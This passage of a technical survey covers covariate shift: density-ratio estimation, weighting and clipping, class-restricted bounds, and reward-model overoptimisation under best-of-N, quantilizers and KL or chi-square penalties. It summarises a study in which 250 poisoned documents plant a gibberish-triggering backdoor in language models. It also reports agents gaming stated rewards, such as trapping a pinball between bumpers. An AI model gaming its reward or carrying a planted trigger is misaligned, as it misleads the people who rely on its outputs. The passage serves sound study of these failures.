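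The classifier that checks for a large ratio can also estimate it. If it sees equal numbers of training and deployment queries and assigns query x a probability c(x) of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is

ŵ(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

For a mountain query, the correct c is 8/9, which gives a ratio of 8. When c is near 1, a small error in c changes the ratio greatly, so raising c from 0.990 to 0.999 raises the ratio from 99 to 999.

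*Kernel mean matching* chooses a weight for each training query so that the weighted training averages of many functions of the query match their deployment averages. It does not estimate densities, but the basic method gives weights only at the training points, so it is hard to tune by checking the weights on held-out data, as Sugiyama and colleagues note.

Their own method, the *Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure* (KLIEP), learns a function that can be evaluated anywhere:

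1. Place bell-shaped functions at deployment queries, where the ratio tends to be large, and let ŵ be a sum of these functions with non-negative coefficients.
2. Choose the coefficients that maximise the average of ln ŵ over the deployment sample, subject to ŵ averaging 1 over the training sample.
3. Repeat for several widths of the bell curves and keep the width with the highest average of ln ŵ on held-out deployment queries.

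The second step minimises the KL divergence from Q to the estimated deployment distribution ŵ·P, which is a convex problem. In the KLIEP paper's simulations, KLIEP tended to do better than existing methods, including one based on a classifier.

Least squares can also estimate the density ratio w without estimating either density. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) show in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* that the mean squared error E_P[(w − g)²] of a candidate g equals E_P[g²] − 2E_Q[g] plus a constant, and both averages can be estimated from samples. They fit neural networks this way and allow w to be unbounded, provided that large values are sufficiently rare in training and that w grows no faster than a power of the measurements. Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls as n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), where d is the number of measurements and β is the smoothness of w. For d = 10 and β =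 1, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. They also find conditions under which an unweighted fit does nearly as well.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate a *relative ratio* that compares Q with a mixture of P and Q:

φ = w/(αw + 1 − α).

For a mixing share α of 1/2, φ never exceeds 2, even where w is infinite. The method caps the estimate of φ just below this maximum and converts it back by w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). The conversion magnifies errors where w is large. For example, if w is 100, φ is about 1.98, but an estimate of 1.99 would give a w of 199. The cap therefore has to rise slowly as the sample sizes grow.

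Liu and colleagues calculate how many unlabelled queries are needed for an estimated ratio to work nearly as well as a known one in later regression. If all moments of w are finite, n labelled queries require about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled queries from each distribution, where ι is at least 1/2 and is larger for smoother relative ratios. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled queries would require a million unlabelled queries from each distribution for ι = 1 and 100 million for ι = 1/2. Web text might supply that many, but a new product with few users could not.

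### Clipping and normalising

Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, θ) for some threshold θ. This reduces the variance but omits part of the loss on queries with ratios above θ. If the loss is at most B, the omitted part is on average at most B·E_P[(w − θ)₊], which is the allowance in the bound with an adjustable factor. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimate for the predictor with a deployment loss of 0.0078.

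| Training queries | Original weights | Weights clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0048 |
| 10,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0046 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0045 |

Clipping helps with small samples but does harm with large ones, because its bias of 0.0045 doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The clipped estimate is also too low on average, which is more dangerous than being too high for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

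In the experiment with normal clusters, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, when it made performance worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they result from estimation errors. They got better results by sorting the weights into groups of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average. This method ranges from no weighting, with a single group, to full weighting, with one query per group. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, training converged faster than with the original weights.

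Normalising divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate always lies between the smallest and largest observed loss, and the density ratio only has to be known up to a constant factor. Normalising also adds a small bias. Cortes and colleagues show that normalised and ordinary weights are close, with high probability, when χ² is finite and the sample is large. If deployment is very far from training, both versions fail. The ordinary weights are then likely to be almost all near zero, so an event and its opposite both appear to have almost no probability. Normalising makes the weights sum to one, but a single query may supply most of that total.

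Metelli and colleagues prove that neither version achieves the best possible error guarantee at high confidence. As δ shrinks, the error that ordinary weighting can guarantee with probability 1 − δ grows as 1/√δ, whereas their lower bound grows only as √ln(1/δ). They therefore replace each weight with a generalised average of the weight and 1. With suitable settings, this matches the lower bound for large samples. It also limits extreme weights smoothly, which makes it suitable for training by gradient methods.

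### Errors in the ratio and doubly robust estimates

If a developer uses an estimated ratio ŵ, the weighted average acquires a bias of E_P[(ŵ − w)·ℓ], which more labelled data can't remove. *Doubly robust* estimation reduces it with a second model. The developer trains a pilot model m̂ to predict the loss on each query, averages its predictions over unlabelled deployment queries, and uses the labelled data only to correct them:

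(1/n_Q) Σ m̂(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)·(ℓᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)),

where the x′ⱼ are n_Q deployment queries. If m(x) is the true expected loss on x, the bias is

E_P[(ŵ − w)·(m − m̂)].

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is zero if either the estimated ratio or the pilot model is exact, and otherwise it is at most the product of their root mean squared errors. Suppose the estimated ratio for rare queries is 50 instead of 100, and is correct elsewhere. Plain weighting then underestimates the deployment loss by 0.0025. If the pilot model predicts a loss of 0.4 on rare queries, whose true loss is 0.505, the doubly robust estimate is too low by 0.0005. But when the labelled sample contains no rare queries, the pilot model must extrapolate to predict their loss, and the correction term can't improve that prediction.

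Lee and Ma prove finite-sample bounds for the corresponding training method, in which the pilot model predicts the outcome instead of the loss. They treat both models as black boxes and assume that the models' outputs are bounded and that the class of predictors contains the true answer. The excess squared loss in deployment is then at most four times the product of the two models' root mean squared errors, plus terms for sampling error and the complexity of the class. If each error is 0.1, their product is 0.01. In the bound for plain weighting, the ratio error isn't multiplied by the pilot model's error, so the ratio estimate must converge about as fast as 1/√n to be competitive. The doubly robust method does better if both models converge slightly faster than n^(−1/4).

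Plain weighting may sometimes be less sensitive to errors in the ratio than this comparison suggests. In *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Yu, Zhou and Liu (2026) prove that if the true risk has a property they call derivative vanishing, the excess-risk bound depends on the ratio error only through its fourth power. An error of 0.1 would then contribute on the order of 0.0001.

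### Weighted training of deep networks

Weighting the training examples changes which errors a model avoids at the expense of others, but a network large enough to fit every training example can avoid all training errors at once. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting by class affects such networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained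 to recognise paraphrases.

The experiments followed a theoretical result about linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, continued training on logarithmic loss moves the boundary toward the one with the widest margin, whose position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, stops training from reaching that boundary, and in the experiments it restored part of the weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found L2 regularisation an unsatisfactory remedy because the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

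Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the finding mathematically. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the bound they derived for training that stops after finitely many steps still depends on the weights, through the margin and the balance between the two distributions. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of weighting fades. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites work that overcame the problem in models that can fit all their training data by using the vector scaling loss, which changes the loss function instead of multiplying it by a weight. Its own analysis concerns smaller models, for which ordinary weights still matter. These results don't affect the use of weights to evaluate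 a finished network on held-out queries.

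## Smaller factors that use the limits of the predictor

The density ratio allows a predictor's errors to sit on any queries at all, including exactly those that become more frequent. Many predictors can't be wrong in such an arbitrary pattern. If a straight line has the wrong slope, for example, it misses on common queries as well as on rare ones, so the training error reveals some of the problem. A developer who knows what kind of predictor is in use can therefore replace W by the *class-restricted factor*

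K = largest value of E_Q[e]/E_P[e] over all predictors in the class,

where e is again the excess loss over the true answers. By definition, the deployment average is at most K·ε for every predictor in the class. K never exceeds W, because the bound W·ε already holds for each of them. If the class contains every possible predictor, K equals W.

A small class can still have a large factor. The forecasters that give one number for both towns differ only in that number, but their K is 8, equal to W, because the one that gives 0.3 is wrong only in the mountains. If every forecaster in a class is wrong by the same amount in both towns, K is 1. The factor is small when no predictor in the class can be right on the common queries and badly wrong on the rare ones.

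### Linear predictors

Suppose a predictor's answer is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(x), and the true mean outcome is also such a sum, θ*·φ(x). Write v = θ − θ* for the error in the coefficients. The squared excess on a query is (v·φ(x))², and its training average is

E_P[e] = vᵀΣ_P v, with Σ_P = E_P[φφᵀ].

Σ_P is the covariance matrix of the features if they average zero, and Σ_Q is the same matrix for deployment. K is then the largest value of vᵀΣ_Q v / vᵀΣ_P v. Substituting u = Σ_P^(1/2) v turns the denominator into the squared length of u and puts the matrix Σ_P^(−1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(−1/2) in the numerator. The maximum is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, which has the same eigenvalues as Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q. Hence

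K = λ_max(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q).

Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The first has variance 1 in both training and deployment, while the second, z, has variance 0.01 in training and 1 in deployment. Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so K is 100. The density ratio depends only on z and equals 0.1·exp(49.5z²), which grows without limit. The chi-square divergence is also infinite, because it is finite only when the training standard deviation of z is more than about 0.71 times the deployment one, and here it is 0.1 times.

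| Coefficients that are wrong by 0.1 | Training excess | Deployment excess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0101 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Second only | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

Bounds based on the density ratio ignore any relationship between the error at z = 3, a value that almost never occurs in training, and the error at z = 0.1. In a linear predictor, the same wrong coefficient causes both errors. If only the second coefficient is wrong, the squared error at z = 3 is 900 times the squared error at z = 0.1.

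The improvement is largest when there are many measurements. For 1,000 normal measurements whose means each move from 0 to 0.3, the chi-square factor was 10³⁹ and even the exact worst case was vacuous. For linear predictors without a constant term, K is 1 + 1,000 × 0.09 = 91. When the standard deviation of each of 100 measurements grows by 20%, the chi-square factor is about 47,000 and K is 1.44.

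K can also be finite when none of the deployment queries can occur in training. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the case of a feature that takes discrete values in training and a continuous range in deployment. Suppose a measurement is −1 or 1 with equal probability in training and uniform between them in deployment. The density ratio is infinite, but a straight-line predictor with error a + bx has a mean squared error of a² + b² in training and a² + b²/3 in deployment, so K is 1.

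All of this assumes that the true answers are linear as well. If they are not, the best linear predictor in training may differ from the best one in deployment. Hanneke and Kpotufe bound the deployment excess in that case by

2·λ_max(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q)·ε + 2δ,

where excess now means excess over the best linear predictor under each distribution, and δ is the deployment excess of the predictor that is best in training. The single-number forecasters have one feature, the constant 1, so the eigenvalue is 1. The best number in training is 0.35 and δ is 0.1225. For the forecaster that quotes 0.3, the bound is 0.25 and the true excess over the best deployment number is 0.16. More training data would reduce ε but not δ.

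### Errors that depend only on a summary

Sometimes the error depends on a query only through a summary s(x), such as the town in a rain question. The averages of e then depend only on how often each summary occurs, and

E_Q[e] ≤ W_s·ε, where W_s is the largest value of Q(s)/P(s).

The ratio for a summary is the average of w(x) over the training queries that share it. An average can't exceed the maximum, so W_s is at most W. Averaging also can't increase the variance, so the chi-square divergence between the summary distributions is at most χ².

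This can keep the factor from exploding for long texts, provided that both the predictor's answer and the right answer depend only on the summary. Even if the hiking club's members write differently from other people, the factor is still 8 as long as the program responds only to the town and the chance of rain depends only on the town. Similarly, the black border on training images does no harm if the classifier ignores it.

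*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2019) gives an example in which training queries are distributed uniformly on the surface of one sphere and deployment queries uniformly on the surface of a larger sphere with the same centre. The true labelling and every classifier in the class divide space by a plane through the centre. Whether a classifier is right therefore depends only on a query's direction from the centre, and directions have the same distribution on both spheres. Each classifier has the same error rate in training and deployment, even though no query occurs in both distributions.

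Learned predictors seldom ignore a feature completely, but they may depend on it in a simple way. Simchowitz and colleagues study predictors that add a simple function of one feature to a complex function of another. In their bound, the deployment excess is at most

2·(W_both × training excess of the simple part + W_complex × total training excess).

W_both is the largest ratio for the two features together, and W_complex is the largest ratio for the complex feature alone. Suppose W_both is 100, W_complex is 2, the total training excess is 0.01, and the simple part has an excess of 0.0001. The bound is then 0.06, while the standard bound is 1. If the two features are independent in training, the largest ratio for the simple feature alone can replace W_both.

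The bound helps only if the simple part has a much smaller error than the whole. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary least squares often achieves this, because it learns the simple part at a rate that depends only weakly on the complexity of the complex part. They assume that the true mean has the same additive form and that the complex part can absorb any of the simple part's error that is predictable from the complex feature.

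### Transfer exponents

K can be infinite even when the deployment error goes to zero with the training error. Suppose a query is a number x between 0 and 1, with density 3x² in training and a uniform density in deployment. The right answer is always "yes", but each classifier outputs "yes" only above some threshold t. It is wrong between 0 and t, so its error rate is t³ in training and t in deployment. The density ratio 1/(3x²) has no upper limit, so K is infinite, but the deployment error is always the cube root of the training error. For example, a training error of 0.001 implies a deployment error of 0.1.

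Hanneke and Kpotufe describe such cases by a *transfer exponent* ρ, which satisfies

deployment excess ≤ (C·ε)^(1/ρ)

for every predictor in the class and some constant C. Here ρ is 3 and C is 1. An ordinary factor K corresponds to ρ = 1 and C = K. The chi-square bound for capped losses gives every class an exponent of 2, with C = (1 + χ²)B.

The exponent depends on the direction of the shift. If training is uniform and deployment has density 3t², a training error of 0.1 becomes a deployment error of 0.001, and ρ is 1/3. Hanneke and Kpotufe call exponents below 1 super-transfer. Training examples can then be more useful than the same number of deployment examples, because more of the training examples lie close to the boundary between the two answers.

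Their main theorem covers a learner with n labelled training queries and m labelled deployment queries. It assumes that the best classifier in the class is the same for both distributions. Let D be the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and let a_P and a_Q be numbers between 0 and 1 that are higher when the labels are less noisy. Up to constants and logarithms, the best deployment excess that any learner can guarantee is the smaller of

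(D/n)^(1/((2 − a_P)ρ)) and (D/m)^(1/(2 − a_Q)).

The matching lower bound holds for ρ of at least 1 and D of at least 9. With D = 10, ρ = 3 and almost no label noise, a million training labels give an excess of about 0.02. About 460 deployment labels would give the same excess.

Since the guarantee is the smaller of two terms, a learner could achieve it by ignoring the less informative dataset. In their later paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe show when using both is better. Suppose one image classifier relies on an object's shape and another on the colour of the background, and both do well in training. The background colour is misleading in deployment, so the largest deployment excess for a given training excess is high. A few deployment labels can rule out the second classifier, which shrinks the class and lowers this maximum. The learner can then use the large training set to fine-tune the first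 classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that this kind of improvement never occurs for a convex loss over a convex class, a setting that includes linear regression.

### Smooth functions

A weaker restriction is that similar queries have similar answers. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, assume that the true answers at two points differ by at most L times their distance to the power β, where β is at most 1. To answer a deployment query, their method averages the training outcomes within a distance h of it. With n training queries, about n·P(x, h) of them lie that close to x, where P(x, h) is the training probability of the region. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to that number. Averaged over deployment queries, this gives a mean squared error of order

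L²h^(2β) + G(h)/n, with G(h) = E_Q[1/P(x, h)].

The first term is the error from treating nearby answers as equal. A larger h increases this error and reduces the second term. G measures how sparsely training covers the neighbourhoods of deployment queries, and it can be finite even when the density ratio at single points is infinite.

Suppose that queries lie between 0 and 1, and that G(h) grows no faster than a constant times h^(−α) as h shrinks, with α at least 1. The best choice of h then gives an error of order n^(−2β/(2β + α)). Pathak and colleagues prove that no method can do better for every pair of distributions with the same α. If the density ratio has a maximum W, their bound is the same for n training queries as for n/W deployment queries.

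The pair with densities 3t² and 1 has infinite W and χ², but its α is 2. For β = 1, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2). An earlier kind of transfer exponent, which Kpotufe and Martinet defined by comparing the probabilities of small regions, would give a rate of n^(−2/5). If we ignore constants, the error with a million training queries is 0.001 at the first rate and 0.004 at the second, compared with 0.0001 without a shift.

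Zamolodtchikov (2026) points out in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* that both measures become infinite when queries have no upper or lower limit, and instead uses the average E_Q[p(x)^(−γ)], where p is the training density. The largest γ that keeps this average finite indicates how much of deployment falls where training data are sparse. With d measurements and training data alone, the error is of order n^(−r) or n^(−γ), whichever shrinks more slowly, up to logarithmic factors, where r = 2β/(2β + d). The theorem requires the training probability of a small ball to be roughly proportional to the density at its centre, which is true of exponential distributions but not normal ones.

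Suppose a single measurement has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in training. If the deployment mean is 1.25, the index is 0.8. This exceeds r, which is 2/3 for β = 1, so the shift doesn't slow learning, even though W is infinite. If the deployment mean is 4, the index is 0.25 and the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4). A million training queries then give an error of about 0.03, and 1,000 labelled deployment queries would give 0.01. Zamolodtchikov's method reduces the error to about 0.005 by using both sets and relying on each where it is denser.

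### Kernel regression and maximum likelihood

If the class is limited in the right way, a developer may not need to weight the training examples at all. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression. This method fits a function from a very rich class by minimising the squared training error plus λ times a measure of the function's roughness. The class has infinitely many features of decreasing importance. When the importance of the j-th feature falls as 1/j² and W is finite, unweighted kernel ridge regression has a deployment error of order

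(W·σ²·log n/n)^(2/3),

where σ² is the noise variance. No method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor for every pair of distributions with the same W. The developer needs only an upper limit on the ratio, to set λ. The main reason it works is that W also limits K for the features, so estimates that are accurate on average in training can't be too inaccurate in deployment.

A fixed limit on roughness works as well as a penalty when there is no shift, but it can fail here. Ma and colleagues construct cases in which the error of the constrained fit is at least of order W³/n². For a million training queries and a W of 10,000, this bound is of order 1, while the penalised fit has an error of about 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constraint causes some errors in the fit, and the training distribution determines where they occur. A penalty avoids this if λ shrinks as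 W grows, which lets the fitted function be rougher than the true one.

If W is infinite but χ² is finite, as when the variance of a normally distributed measurement rises from 0.9 to 1, the unweighted method loses its guarantee. In this case, Ma and colleagues weight each example by its density ratio, clipped at √(n(1 + χ²)). For D features, the error is of order (1 + χ²)·D·σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with √((1 + χ²)·D/n) in the earlier analysis by Cortes and colleagues. With 1 + χ² = 3.68, D = 10, σ² = 1 and 10,000 examples, these expressions are about 0.004 and 0.06. The theorem also requires the individual features to be bounded.

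For models with a fixed number of parameters, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, need no limit on the density ratio. They assume that the model class contains the true conditional distribution, along with technical conditions on smoothness and sample size. Ordinary maximum likelihood, fitted to training data without weights, then has a deployment excess of order

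Tr(I_Q·I_P⁻¹)/n.

The Fisher information matrices I_P and I_Q measure how much an average query from each distribution reveals about the parameters. The inverse of I_P describes the errors in the estimated parameters, and I_Q describes how much those errors increase the loss in deployment. A matching lower bound shows that no other method, weighted or not, can do better by more than a constant factor.

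In linear regression with unit noise, the two matrices are Σ_P and Σ_Q. The trace of Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q is the sum of its eigenvalues, while K is the largest eigenvalue. In the example with two features, the trace is 101, compared with 2 without shift, so the expected excess is about 50 times as large. With 1,000 measurements that each shift by 0.3, the trace is 1,090 instead of 1,000. The worst linear predictor has a factor of 91, but sampling noise spreads the error over 1,000 directions, and only one of them has that factor. The expected excess of least squares therefore rises by only 9%, although every bound based on the density ratio is vacuous here.

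The assumption that the model class contains the truth is essential. Without it, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong predictor however much data it has, as it does for the single-number forecasters. Ge and colleagues show that weighted likelihood still works in this setting if W is finite, and that it is optimal in some specially constructed cases.

They argue that modern models are flexible enough to make the assumption approximately true. But flexibility also enlarges the class of predictors, and so the range of errors a predictor can make. The theorem limits this effect by fixing the number of parameters and requiring a large enough sample, but neither condition is easy to verify for a large neural network.

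### Neural networks

Encouraging early evidence on neural networks came from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021), which compared many image classifiers on their original test sets and on shifted ones. For many shifts, accuracy after the shift rose almost linearly with the original accuracy once both were rescaled. This suggests that ordinary training produces networks whose errors before and after a shift move together, as those of linear predictors do. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that the networks in their experiments, on synthetic data, images and imitation of recorded behaviour, were consistently more resilient to shifts in simple features than in complex ones.

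The correlation has exceptions. Miller and colleagues reported some themselves, including certain artificial corruptions of images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) found cases where networks with higher accuracy before the shift did worse after it, and warned that earlier studies could have missed this pattern by testing too narrow a selection of models. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) showed that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can also reverse the correlation. Even a perfect correlation would describe only the networks tested, whereas K depends on the worst network in the class.

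A network's errors can be concentrated on a narrow set of inputs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

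The experiment shows that the class contains networks that, measured against clean text, are accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong on one rare kind of query. It does not show that clean data would produce such errors by accident. It is also not a case of covariate shift, because gibberish is the expected continuation in the poisoned documents.

Suppose one in a million clean training queries contains the trigger. A network with an excess loss of 0.001 on ordinary queries and 1 on triggered ones has an ε of 0.001001, almost the same as a network with an excess loss of 0.001 everywhere. If every deployment query contains the trigger, the first network's excess loss is 1, about 1,000 times its ε. As its excess loss on ordinary queries approaches zero, this ratio approaches a million, which is W. K therefore equals W for any class that includes networks that are wrong on an arbitrary small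 set of queries and right everywhere else, so restricting the predictor to such a class does not reduce the factor. A smaller factor would require a limit on which of these networks training returns. The accuracy correlations are some evidence of such a limit for ordinary data, but 250 documents were enough to break it.

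## When an optimizer chooses the queries

In the examples so far, the deployment mix did not depend on the predictor's errors. The hiking club asks about the mountains because its members walk there, and the program happens to forecast badly there. When an optimizer uses the predictor to choose among options, the deployment mix depends on the predictor's output, including its errors.

Suppose a company trains a *reward model* to predict how highly people would rate a response to a prompt. Each query is a prompt paired with a candidate response. The training responses come from a language model, the base model, and the company then uses the reward model's scores to decide which responses users see. For a given prompt, P is the base model's distribution over responses, and Q is the distribution of the selected responses.

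A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selecting by score favors both kinds. Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of base responses, but the other 0.1% are worthless and it gives them the highest score, 1. Its squared error is 1 on the worthless responses and 0 on the rest, so the average, ε, is 0.001. A system that searched until it found the highest score would return a worthless response every time. Weaker selection increases the error less, and for several common selection rules the largest ratio W has a simple limit.

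### The ratios that selection rules allow

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the response's base probability. The density ratio between the selected and base distributions is therefore at most N, and the average error on selected responses is at most N·ε.

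With ε = 0.001 and errors capped at 1, this bound is 0.016 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 10,000. In the example, the system returns a worthless response whenever the N draws include one, so the actual error is 1 − 0.999^N, or 0.0159 for N = 16 and 0.99995 for N = 10,000. The bound is nearly exact for N = 16 but vacuous for N = 10,000, because selection can fail almost every time with that many draws.

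If no two responses have the same score, a response that outscores a share u of base responses has the ratio N·u^(N−1). Averaging over u gives

1 + χ² = N²/(2N − 1) and KL(Q‖P) = ln N − 1 + 1/N.

For N = 10,000, the chi-square factor is about 5,000, but the KL divergence is only 8.2. A KL divergence that seems small can therefore correspond to very strong selection.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. This is deployment on a subset of the training population, so the density ratio is 1/q inside the subset and 0 outside. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. If a common response straddles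 the cut-off, the quantilizer gives it only the probability left over from the higher-scoring responses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the ratio for such a response is still at most 1/q.

No other rule with the same limit on the density ratio achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer, for the same reason that the worst deployment mix with a largest ratio of W is the worst 1/W share of training queries. For example, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 selects responses that on average outscore 97% of responses from the base distribution. Best-of-16 has the same limit of 16, but its selected responses outscore 94% on average.

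Developers often train a language model to produce high-scoring responses directly. In *KL-regularized* reinforcement learning, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model:

E_Q[r] − β·KL(Q‖P).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(y) to zero makes r(y) − β ln w(y) the same for every response y, so

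w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = E_P[exp(r/β)].

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1 and no ratio exceeds exp(R/β). Halving β squares this limit. For R = 1, it is 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,026 at β = 0.1.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-square divergence. If the penalty is β·χ²/2, the optimum is

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

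where λ makes w average 1 over the base distribution. The ratio now grows linearly with the reward and can't exceed 1 + R/β.

| Selection rule | Limit on W | W·ε for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 0.016 |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 (vacuous) |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |
| KL penalty, R = 1, β = 0.2 | 148 | 0.15 |
| KL penalty, R = 1, β = 0.1 | 22,026 | 22 (vacuous) |
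| Chi-square penalty, R = 1, β = 0.1 | 11 | 0.011 |

The limits for the two penalties apply only at the exact optimum. A network that approximates it through gradient training may have larger density ratios on some responses. All the limits also assume that prompts are as frequent as in training. If prompts can become up to 8 times as frequent and the system then picks the best of 16 responses, the combined limit is 8 × 16 = 128.

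Carey tested quantilizers on three video-game and simulation tasks where the stated reward differed from the intended one. In a pinball game, for instance, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, so Carey's true score included a penalty for this trick. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher true scores. But imitating all the human demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers only approximated the distribution in the theorem, because they were neural networks trained on the best of a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations per task.

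The guarantee did not apply in the other two tasks because the stated reward could understate the true one by any amount. Large understatements can offset large overstatements in the base average, much as negative excess losses did for the single-number forecasters. Carey shows that if the stated reward never understates the true one by more than c, and exceeds it by at most k on average over the demonstrations, then a quantilizer's average overstatement is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. When c = 0, this is the ordinary density-ratio bound.

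### From reward error to regret

A developer cares less about the reward model's error than about *regret*, the true reward that the system loses compared with a better policy. A policy is a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over responses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sufficiently small training error guarantees low regret if training covers every option. But for any fixed error, there are training distributions under which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret.

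The construction by Fluri and colleagues needs only a bad policy whose behaviour has a training probability below ε. A reward model can be exactly right everywhere else and give this behaviour the maximum reward. Its training error is then below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal according to the model. Choosing the training data more carefully may not help if there are many ways to fail. Among 1,000 bad behaviours with no queries in common, at least one must have a training probability of 0.001 or less. Fluri and colleagues also prove that similar failures remain possible with a penalty for leaving the base policy. These are worst cases and do not show how often trained reward models have such errors.

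Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how regret depends on N. Let ε be the reward model's mean squared error on base responses, and let C be the chi-square factor 1 + χ² of the better policy relative to the base model. Up to constants, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R·C·ln(R/√ε)/N + √(N·ε),

once N is larger than C by a logarithmic factor. The first term is the risk that the N draws include no response as good as the better policy's, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk from overrated responses. Since no ratio exceeds N, the mean squared error on selected responses is at most N·ε, and the average absolute error is at most its square root. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.13 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 10,000, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

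A better proof could not remove the second term in general, because Huang and colleagues construct problems where regret grows as √(N·ε), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for every N there is a problem with C of order 1 on which best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(1/3). The lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order √(C·ε). For ε = 0.001 and C = 1, ignoring constants, the lower bound for best-of-N is 0.1 and the lowest regret that can be guaranteed is about 0.03.

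Best-of-N falls short because N has two functions. A larger N is the only way to find better responses, and it also raises the limit on the ratio. The alternative in the same paper, called InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two by sampling from the chi-square optimum:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) is 1.
2. Draw responses again and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β).
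3. Return the first accepted response, or a final base response if the system accepts none.

Here β limits the density ratio, and N only has to be about R/β for the sampling to work. Increasing N further can't push the regret above the guaranteed level. Sampling from the KL optimum in the same way would take about exp(R/β) draws.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school and competition mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions, with 20,000 responses per prompt and four reward models. With the smallest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 responses lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the chi-square method raised it by 0.9%, a gain within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-square method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.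 The comparison also gave the chi-square method an advantage, because they tuned β but kept N fixed. They explain best-of-N's strong results by noting that when answers are either right or wrong, the best policy can spread its probability over correct answers in proportion to their base probabilities. Its density ratio is then the same for every correct answer, so its largest ratio equals its average ratio C, and a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

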